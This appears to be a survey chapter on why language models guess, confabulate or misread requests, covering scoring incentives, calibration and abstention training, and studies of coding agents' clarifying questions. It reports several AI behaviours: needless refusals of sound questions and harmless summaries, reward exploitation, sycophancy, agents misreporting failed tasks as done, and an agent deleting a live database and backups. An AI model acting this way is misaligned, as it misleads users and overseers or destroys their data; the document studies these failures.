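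Accuracy alone doesn't show how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6 percent correctly and 76.8 percent incorrectly. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 16.0 percent correctly but only 20.8 percent incorrectly, because it declined most of the questions. When both models were told to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8 percent, slightly above o4-mini's.

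GPT-5-mini had also mostly been declining questions it would have gotten wrong. About 43 percent of its answers were correct when it was free to decline, but only about 9 percent of the additional answers it gave when told to guess were correct, judging by the change in its totals.

In another experiment, the researchers tried a simple safeguard on four leading models from late 2025. Each model answered a question twice, checked whether its answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't.

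| Model | Accuracy under ordinary scoring, without and with the safeguard | Score with a stated penalty of 1 point, without and with the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The safeguard reduced errors in every model, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. Kalai and colleagues therefore want ordinary tests to state the penalty for a wrong answer in each question, so that a model can use it to decide whether to guess or abstain.

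The experiment shows that accuracy scores reward guessing, but it does not show that pursuing high scores made these models guess. Developers also test for false statements, and GPT-5-mini is evidence that a company can release a model that often abstains even while most leaderboards penalize abstaining. Stating the penalty for errors did not stop the guessing either. When each error lost 3 or 9 points, all four models without the safeguard scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question. They had either misjudged their chances of being right or failed to adjust to the penalty.

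### From unknown facts to misread inputs

The argument is about facts, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't cover some misunderstandings. In their example, a user who means land lines asks about phones, and the model answers about mobile phones. Their definition of an error doesn't include this case because nothing in the question or the answer is wrong.

It does cover some mistakes about the input itself. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The model receives the word in pieces such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled the word out and found one D. The right answer depends only on the text, so a grader can mark the response without asking the user anything.

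Extending the scoring argument to the tenant's date requires three assumptions. The grader must know what the tenant meant, a clarifying question must score better than a wrong answer, and the model's confidence must account for the chance that it has misread the message. The last is the hardest to satisfy. With 900 American and 100 British tenants, "March" is right 89.1 percent of the time. If a correct answer scores 1 point and a wrong one loses 9, answering scores 0.891 − 0.109 × 9 = −0.09 on average, so the model should ask. But if the model's confidence is 99 percent, its expected score for answering is 0.90, so it answers. The penalty doesn't prevent this error because it only discourages answers in which the model has low confidence.

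### What raters reward

Much of the scoring in post-training comes from people, who compare pairs of replies. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices and then scores many more replies than people could read. If raters prefer confident answers, the assistant will learn to sound confident.

There is some evidence that raters prefer confident replies. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou et al., 2024) examined collections of human comparisons between replies and found that people were biased against those that expressed uncertainty. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng et al., 2025) found that reward models preferred replies with high stated confidence, whatever their quality. Raters may also reward agreement. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) reported that both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written reply that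 agreed with the user's view over a correct one. A rater who doesn't know that a premise is false is unlikely to reward a model for rejecting it.

Calibration also changes during post-training. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 found that the probabilities the model gave to multiple-choice options initially matched its accuracy closely, but matched it less well after reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage in which the model learns from rewards. This result is weak evidence about stated confidence, which can behave differently. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that models trained on human feedback were better calibrated in their stated confidence than in their probabilities.

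#### Overconfidence without raters

Human preferences cannot be the only cause, because overconfidence also appears when no person judges the replies. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. A program gave one point for each right answer and none for a wrong one. Accuracy rose from 39.7 to 63.0 percent, but the trained model's stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.37, a Brier score of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. A model that reported 100 percent confidence in every answer would get these same figures, since 1 − 0.63 = 0.37. On six other sets of questions, accuracy was 53.9 percent and the calibration error was 0.46, which again suggests the model was almost always certain.

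The untrained model was also overconfident, with a calibration error of 0.53 on the original questions and 0.40 on the others. Training for right answers reduced the error on the original questions, where it improved accuracy, but increased it on the others. Stated confidence did not separate right answers from wrong ones in either case.

The Tülu 3 results from Kirichenko and colleagues are also evidence that raters are not the main cause, because the stage that used preferences between replies mostly improved abstention. On questions with a missing detail, abstention dropped sharply in the first stage, when the model was imitating example replies. The researchers suspect that the examples included too few questions of this kind. If so, developers could fix the problem by adding more of them, without changing anyone's preferences.

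### Accepting what a speaker takes for granted

A model that goes along with a false premise may be following a rule of ordinary conversation. If someone says "I have to pick up my sister at the airport", colleagues who didn't know about a sister just accept that there is one. The philosopher David Lewis called this accommodation in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game* (1979). When a remark requires something that listeners had not yet taken for granted, they normally start taking it for granted unless someone objects.

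Human writing is full of such exchanges, so a model that learns from it should pick up the habit, and training for helpfulness would strengthen the habit. This idea fits Madiraju's experiment, in which models mostly accepted an invented price of $3 and calculated with it. It also fits the way models answer a flawed question and identify the flaw only when asked, since a polite listener may notice a slip and let it pass.

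However, Lewis's account limits accommodation. A listener who knows that the speaker is an only child has good reason to object when the speaker mentions a sibling. A model can be excused for cooperatively accepting a price it doesn't know, but cooperation is a poor excuse for accepting a medical concept it would identify as fictional if asked.

The Moses illusion suggests another difficulty, since most people who seem to tolerate the wrong name have not noticed it. A model's silence could likewise mean either that it tolerated the error or that it missed it. Accommodation is even less able to explain the missing images. A listener can take the speaker's word that an X-ray exists but still not know where the fracture is. And with the tenant's date, the speaker assumes nothing false, so there is nothing to accommodate.

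### Rewarding honest confidence

If rewards encourage guessing, different rewards should discourage it. Damani and colleagues tested this by having the model state a confidence q with each answer and adding the Brier rule to the reward:

reward = c − (q − c)², where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

A right answer at 80 percent confidence scores 1 − 0.04 = 0.96, and a wrong one scores −0.64. If the answer has probability p of being right, the best policy is to report confidence q = p, which scores p² on average. Because p² grows with p, the model still does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

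That second property is easy to lose. Under the Brier rule alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving answers that were sure to be wrong and reporting zero confidence in them. Replacing the squared error with the logarithmic rule, which is also standard, brings the problem back. An answer with a 50 percent chance of being right, reported with 50 percent confidence, would then score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than the zero for a deliberately wrong answer. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that models do exploit such badly designed rewards, and that they lose accuracy mainly on harder questions.

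Each training question came with eight paragraphs. The researchers left both relevant paragraphs in for a third of cases, removed one for another third, and removed both for the rest. The model thus had to judge how much it could conclude from incomplete input.

| Measure | Reward for right answers only | Brier rule added |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, same kind of question | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Calibration error, same kind of question | 0.37 | 0.03 |
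| AUROC, same kind of question | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Accuracy, six other sets | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Calibration error, six other sets | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| AUROC, six other sets | 0.50 | 0.68 |

The rise in AUROC matters most here because it means the model became better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. The improvement carried over to other subjects. Telling the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty, without the new reward, reduced the calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

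The model was still somewhat overconfident, and on unfamiliar kinds of question it sometimes gave high confidence to several incompatible answers. A variant for mathematics, first trained to imitate 500 written examples of uncertainty analysis, had better calibration on other subjects but lower accuracy, at 43.8 percent compared with 47.8 percent for the untrained model. The reward also did not require the model to say what was wrong. When both relevant paragraphs had been removed, the model earned the highest reward by guessing and reporting low confidence, and saying that the source was missing would have counted as a wrong answer.

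### Rewarding "I don't know"

A developer can also reward abstention directly. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and something in between for "I don't know". If abstaining scores 0.8, a model should expect a higher score from answering only when it is more than 80 percent confident. This creates the same incentive as penalizing errors.

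In practice, the usual training methods often failed. They compare a model's attempts at the same problem and reinforce the better ones. Early in training, a weak model gets more reward for abstaining than for trying, so it abstains more and more. Once it always abstains, all its attempts get the same reward and it has nothing left to learn from. With a reward of 0.4 for abstaining, a small Qwen model ended up declining every training problem. In a maze task with a similar choice, the program always gave up when the reward for doing so was 0.3 or more, and almost never gave up when it was 0.1.

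The researchers avoided this by maximising a different quantity:

(1 − r) × log P(right) + r × log(1 − P(wrong)), where r is the reward for abstaining.

The logarithm of the chance of a right answer falls without limit as that chance approaches zero, so a model that has stopped trying still has a strong incentive to start again. The researchers trained one model at five levels of caution, from "always attempt an answer" to "avoid guessing", and stated the level in each prompt.

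On problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters gave wrong answers 79.1 percent of the time at the boldest setting and 8.9 percent at the most cautious. Right answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points, so about 96 of every 100 answers that the cautious setting replaced with "I don't know" would have been wrong. But the model solved at most 20.9 percent of the problems at the boldest setting, so it lost at least about 15 percent of its right answers at the most cautious one. Whether the drop in wrong answers justifies that loss depends on who has to check the work.

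Caution does not always reduce success. The researchers used the same method to train a model to play Minesweeper, where one wrong move ends the game. Rewarding the model for stopping safely raised its win rate from 67.4 to 77.4 percent and lowered its loss rate from 17.0 to 6.0 percent. The researchers suggest that safer play kept the model in positions from which it could still win.

### Does the training carry over to new faults?

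The mathematics problems all had answers, so the model was learning to recognise problems that were too hard for it. Arora and colleagues then tested it on AbstentionBench, where many of the questions are defective. They used the F1 score, which is high only if a model abstains on most of the questions where it should and on few others. The score rose from 0.472 at a low level of caution to 0.677 at the highest, compared with 0.590 for a standard Qwen assistant of the same size. Some of what the model learned about its own limits therefore helped it with defective questions, although questions that are too hard and questions that are defective need different remedies.

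The prompts still told the model how cautious to be, and the result may have depended on that. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model that learned to decline unanswerable questions when half of its training prompts included an instruction to say "I don't know". When the researchers removed the instruction from every test prompt, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. It had learned to follow the instruction rather than to recognize unanswerable questions. Users rarely add such instructions, so a developer would have to include one permanently.

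Other evidence on transfer is also discouraging. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier work in which abstention learned from examples carried over poorly to other subjects and could be lost with further training. Ahmed and colleagues found that a model that had learned to refuse unanswerable questions about real images still described images that were missing.

One response is to train models on problems with a wider range of defects. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) introduces a collection of mathematics problems with five kinds of defect: a missing condition, a vague condition, an unrealistic condition, a question about an object the problem never mentions, and no question at all. Developers can mix such problems into the usual training so that not every problem has an answer.

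Another approach is to reward the explanation as well as the refusal. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model trained with one reward for declining an unanswerable question and another for correctly explaining what is missing or wrong. The model improved at both and kept its performance on answerable questions. A model can easily overuse a bare "I don't know", but it can't earn the second reward without identifying the fault in the question.

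The increase in needless refusals varies widely. Ahmed and colleagues' training, for example, made their model more than five times as likely to refuse a question that came with the right image. Companies that sell assistants have reason to worry about this, because users notice at once when a model refuses a sound question but may never notice when it answers a faulty one.

### Why some models object and others do not

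In Arena's test of nonsense questions written in professional language, Anthropic's best model clearly rejected about nine in ten, while the best models from OpenAI and Google clearly rejected fewer than half. All three developers start from next-word prediction, train on human writing and compete on many of the same leaderboards. These shared pressures can explain why fluent confabulation is common, but not why it is so much rarer in some models. The most likely explanation is differences in post-training. Outsiders cannot see which examples or rewards were responsible, or whether some models learned to spot nonsense or just to object more often.

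A model can score well on nonsense prompts even if its developer has not removed the incentive to guess. When Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 did not answer a factual question correctly, it gave a wrong answer more than half the time instead of abstaining. Training seems to teach models separate habits for different kinds of difficulty, which would also explain why abstention often fails to carry over from one kind to another.

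A model can misread a message without any of the causes above. A model that has taken "03/04" to mean 4 March isn't bluffing, flattering a rater or politely accepting a false premise, and it would answer "March" even if every wrong answer were heavily penalized. Better rewards could help only if the training included such messages, with an answer key that recorded what each tenant meant. A model trained with the Brier rule on the thousand tenants could then learn to report about 89 percent confidence instead of 99, and if asking earned more than 0.89 points, it would learn to ask what the tenant meant. *Abstain-R1* covers only questions whose meaning is clear, and Arora's and Damani's models learned from questions with a fixed answer key, so none of this training provided an opportunity to learn this.

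## Observations of systems in use: when assistants ask, guess or mislead their users

A developer who builds an app on a finished model has to accept how it handles faulty questions. Apple, for example, lets outside developers use a language model of roughly 3 billion parameters that runs on the user's device, typically with no other system checking its answers. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (August 2026), Pandey, Pandey and Raghu reported an audit of the version open to developers. That version differs from the specialised one in Apple's own published results.

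The audit included 110 questions with a false premise, such as questions about things that do not exist. The model declined to answer or challenged the premise 30.9 percent of the time. The other 69.1 percent of the time, it invented an answer and rated its confidence at 80 or more out of 100. It needlessly refused only one of 150 sound questions (0.7 percent), so its refusals were well aimed but far too rare. Three openly available models of similar size did better:

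| Model | Invented an answer to a false-premise question | Refused to summarise a harmless text |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's on-device model | 69.1% | 18.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 26.4% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.7% | 0% |
| Ministral-3B | 7.3% | 0% |

The refused summaries probably have little to do with comprehension, because the summaries Apple's model did write stayed closer to the source than the other models' did. The comparison between models is also imperfect, because Apple's model ran on a laptop and had to fit its answers into a fixed structure, while the others ran on a hosted service. The questions came from test sets, so the 69 percent figure doesn't measure how often ordinary users get invented answers.

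The model's stated confidence averaged 98.8 out of 100 on factual questions and did not separate right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.47). Pandey and colleagues then tested whether users could spot wrong answers from anything else on the screen. For 3,019 confident short answers, they measured 15 visible features, including length, readability and hedging words. A classifier using all 15 reached an AUROC of only about 0.55. Its features did not capture what the answers meant, so users who know the subject could do better, though they are also less likely to need the assistant's answer.

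Asking each question five times and withholding the answer when the replies disagreed reduced confident inventions from 75.0 to 2.6 percent on 76 false-premise questions. With this safeguard, the model answered 29 of 103 factual questions, 24 of them correctly. Without it, the model answered 44 correctly, so the safeguard lowered the number of correct answers by nearly half.

### How often coding agents stop to ask

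Apple's model can only answer or decline, but an assistant in a conversation can also ask what the user means. The best records of this come from coding agents, models that work through programming tasks in steps by editing files and running commands.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on 500,000 sessions with the company's own agent, Claude Code. On the most complex tasks, the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some awareness of its own uncertainty, but adds that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions. Claude itself classified the reasons for the stops. The most common, at 35 percent, was to offer a choice between approaches, and only 13 percent of the stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request.

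In *SWE-chat*, a study from outside Anthropic, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3 percent of turns, much less often than Anthropic reports. Users interrupted their agents in 4.5 percent of turns and objected to the result in another 45.7 percent. The developers were early adopters working on open-source projects, which may explain part of the difference from Anthropic's data.

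Neither set of records shows how many requests needed a clarifying question. To find that out, researchers have to write incomplete instructions themselves, so that they know what is missing.

### What makes an agent ask

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 69 routine maintenance tasks, such as deleting old copies of a project, with 32 versions of each task. Some versions named the exact object to change, while others used only a phrase like "the old one". The agents could act without asking for approval. The table gives each outcome as a share of all runs. In most of the runs not shown, the agent stopped without asking or did not finish.

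| Model | Agent software | Asked a question | Did only what the user intended | Changed the wrong thing or too much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Code | 44.5% | 21.4% | 27.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | OpenCode | 38.3% | 19.8% | 27.9% |
| Codex-5.1-mini | Codex | 31.8% | 15.5% | 32.6% |
| Codex-5.1-mini | OpenCode | 10.5% | 25.3% | 32.2% |
| DeepSeek-v4 | OpenCode | 1.7% | 36.8% | 46.3% |

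DeepSeek-v4 hardly ever asked the user questions, and so it had both the most successes and the most harmful actions. A test that counted only completed tasks would rank it first. How often a model asks also depends on the software around it. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode, and Ji and colleagues suspect this is because Codex gives the model an explicit way to ask the user a question.

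The agents asked more often as the object became less clear. They did not reliably ask more when the purpose was vague, and they asked hardly any more when a mistake would affect a live system that other people shared. Ji and colleagues explain that when the object is unclear, the agent can easily phrase a question, such as which of four folders the user means. A vague purpose doesn't give the agent a list of options to ask about. An unclear object thus produces what Hirst and McRoy called a non-understanding, which gives the hearer a reason to ask.

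Even so, agents often guessed. The share of their actions that were safe fell from 67.9 percent when the instruction named the object precisely to 8.6 percent when the wording was vaguest.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar blind spot when it tested five models and four kinds of agent software on 48 tasks. The agents succeeded 76.5 percent of the time with complete instructions, but only 12.5 percent when the goal was missing. When a rule was missing, such as a ban on opening certain files, they still finished 77.5 percent of the tasks but broke the rule every time, so no run counted as a success.

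That last result should not count as a failure of comprehension, because nothing in the request indicated that a rule existed. It does show which gaps prompt questions. A task is hard to start without a goal but looks complete without one of its rules. Agents asked questions in 8.5 to 10.7 percent of runs with three of the software packages and in 26.6 percent with the fourth. Nobody answered them, but Huang and colleagues estimated that full answers would have raised the success rate from 12.5 to 36.6 percent when the goal was missing, and only from zero to 3.2 percent when a rule was missing.

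### What questions are worth

Agents can complete far more work when they ask questions and get good answers. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) adapted 100 software jobs from the freelance site Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. A second model played the client. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6 of the 100 jobs when it could not ask questions, 49 when it could, and 75 when it had all the requirements from the start. For GLM-5.3 Flash, the figures were 5, 39 and 71. The researchers instructed the agents to clarify important details, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have asked unprompted.

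Asking more often is not enough by itself. In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) had models play users of different ages, jobs and habits, who asked web agents in their own words to do 74 tasks. The agents asked 609 questions, of which only 24 percent concerned something the user had left out. When the researchers required GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting, its average score on these users' requests fell from 0.434 to 0.421. On tasks such as booking or sending a message, where the original instruction was already complete, its score fell from 0.583 to 0.472. Part of that drop comes from the simulation, because the simulated user answered with new conditions that were not part of the task.

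As with faulty questions, a test must include clear requests to show whether an agent asks out of habit. *CLEAT* (2026), which presents a method for training agents to ask questions, reports both the share of vague instructions that prompt a question and the share of all instructions, vague or clear, that the agent handles correctly. Methods with similar scores on the first measure could differ substantially on the second.

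Assistants ask some questions for reasons other than clarifying their instructions. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) describes a programming project in which Claude Code asked the human 35 structured questions, 24 of which included an option to accept the current result or stop. Counting all 35 as requests for clarification would overstate the agent's uncertainty about its instructions.

### Misunderstanding the answer

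An agent can ask the right question, receive a clear answer and still misunderstand what the client wants. The freelance experiment provides rare direct evidence of this. After talking with the client, each agent answered questions about what the client wanted, and a judge model compared its replies with reference answers. Depending on the model, agents gave wrong answers on 2.8 to 6.4 percent of the requirements that the original request had left out but the client had later explained in full, even though the explanation was still in their input.

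Some of these errors may not be misreadings, since the judge also marked a reply wrong if it contained no real answer. But the errors affected the code, which passed its tests 86 to 91 percent of the time for requirements the agent had explained correctly and 34 to 68 percent of the time for those it had got wrong.

The web experiment supports the same conclusion. Scores were lower than for the original instruction in 1,230 cases. In 59.9 percent of these, the agent acted on what the user said but failed to meet at least one requirement. Only 17.1 percent of the losses came entirely from things the user never mentioned. An agent can understand an instruction and still fail to carry it out, so the 59.9 percent is not a rate of misreading. But it suggests that better questions would leave much of the problem unsolved.

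### Public failures

The public hears of misunderstandings mainly when they are damaging or funny. Ji and colleagues describe a damaging one from 2026 at PocketOS, whose software car-rental businesses rely on. An agent was reportedly working on a task in the company's staging environment, a copy used for testing. The instruction did not confine the agent to that copy, and the agent deleted the live database along with backups.

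In spring 2025, people found that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, would explain sayings they had just made up. Engadget's *You can trick Google's AI Overviews into explaining made-up idioms* reports that the feature interpreted "You can't lick a badger twice" to mean that you can't trick the same person twice. This was a sensible guess, but the feature wrongly presented it as the meaning of a real idiom, much as the models in laboratory tests explained invented technical terms.

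In May 2024, after AI Overviews gave a bad answer to "How many rocks should I eat?", Google (2024) named the handling of nonsensical queries as an area to improve. It explained that hardly anyone had asked the question before and that few web pages discussed it seriously. Any changes Google made in response did not stop the feature from explaining the badger saying a year later.

### How people read a model's confidence

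Users could protect themselves if a model's wording showed when it was unsure. Steyvers and Peters report that people rely heavily on phrases such as "I'm not sure", and that current models and people attach roughly similar probabilities to words like "likely". But models seldom use such phrases, and without them people may trust an answer even more than the model's own inflated confidence would justify.

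Liu and colleagues describe the result as a gap between what models know and what users believe the models know. In experiments they cite, people judged a model's accuracy better when its wording reflected its actual confidence. Steyvers and Peters write that superficial features such as length may also sway users, especially those who do not know the subject and so cannot easily judge expertise in it. In the audit of Apple's model, length was among the features that did not help predict whether a confident answer was right. A user who trusts a longer explanation more is then relying on a misleading cue, like the readers who took familiarity for understanding.

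Agents can also mislead users about what they have done. In the web experiment, when the agent reported back, the simulated users judged 56 percent of 800 failed tasks, such as bookings and messages, to be complete. After they saw what had changed on the website, the figure fell to 27 percent. Some of these tasks counted as failures only because the agent had stopped where the user wanted it to. Real people might be more or less suspicious than a model playing a user.

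### Misreadings that nobody reports

Field records mostly capture mistakes that somebody noticed. Baumann and colleagues found that agents rarely signal uncertainty and that errors typically come to light only when users inspect the work. Programmers can run their code and see it fail, but a user who asks for the dose in the second trial and receives "20 milligrams" can't test the answer that way. If the answer is wrong and the user doesn't notice, the log of the conversation contains no sign of the error.

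The logs can also make misunderstandings look more common than they are. A programmer may object because the code is slow or because they have changed the plan, and neither objection means that the agent misunderstood. Public cases are even less representative, since people share the absurd ones and some are fake. Google said in 2024 that some widely shared screenshots showed AI Overviews that had never appeared.

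Neither complaints nor news stories can show how often assistants misread sound requests. A researcher could estimate this by choosing conversations at random, whether or not the user complained, and asking the users what they had meant.
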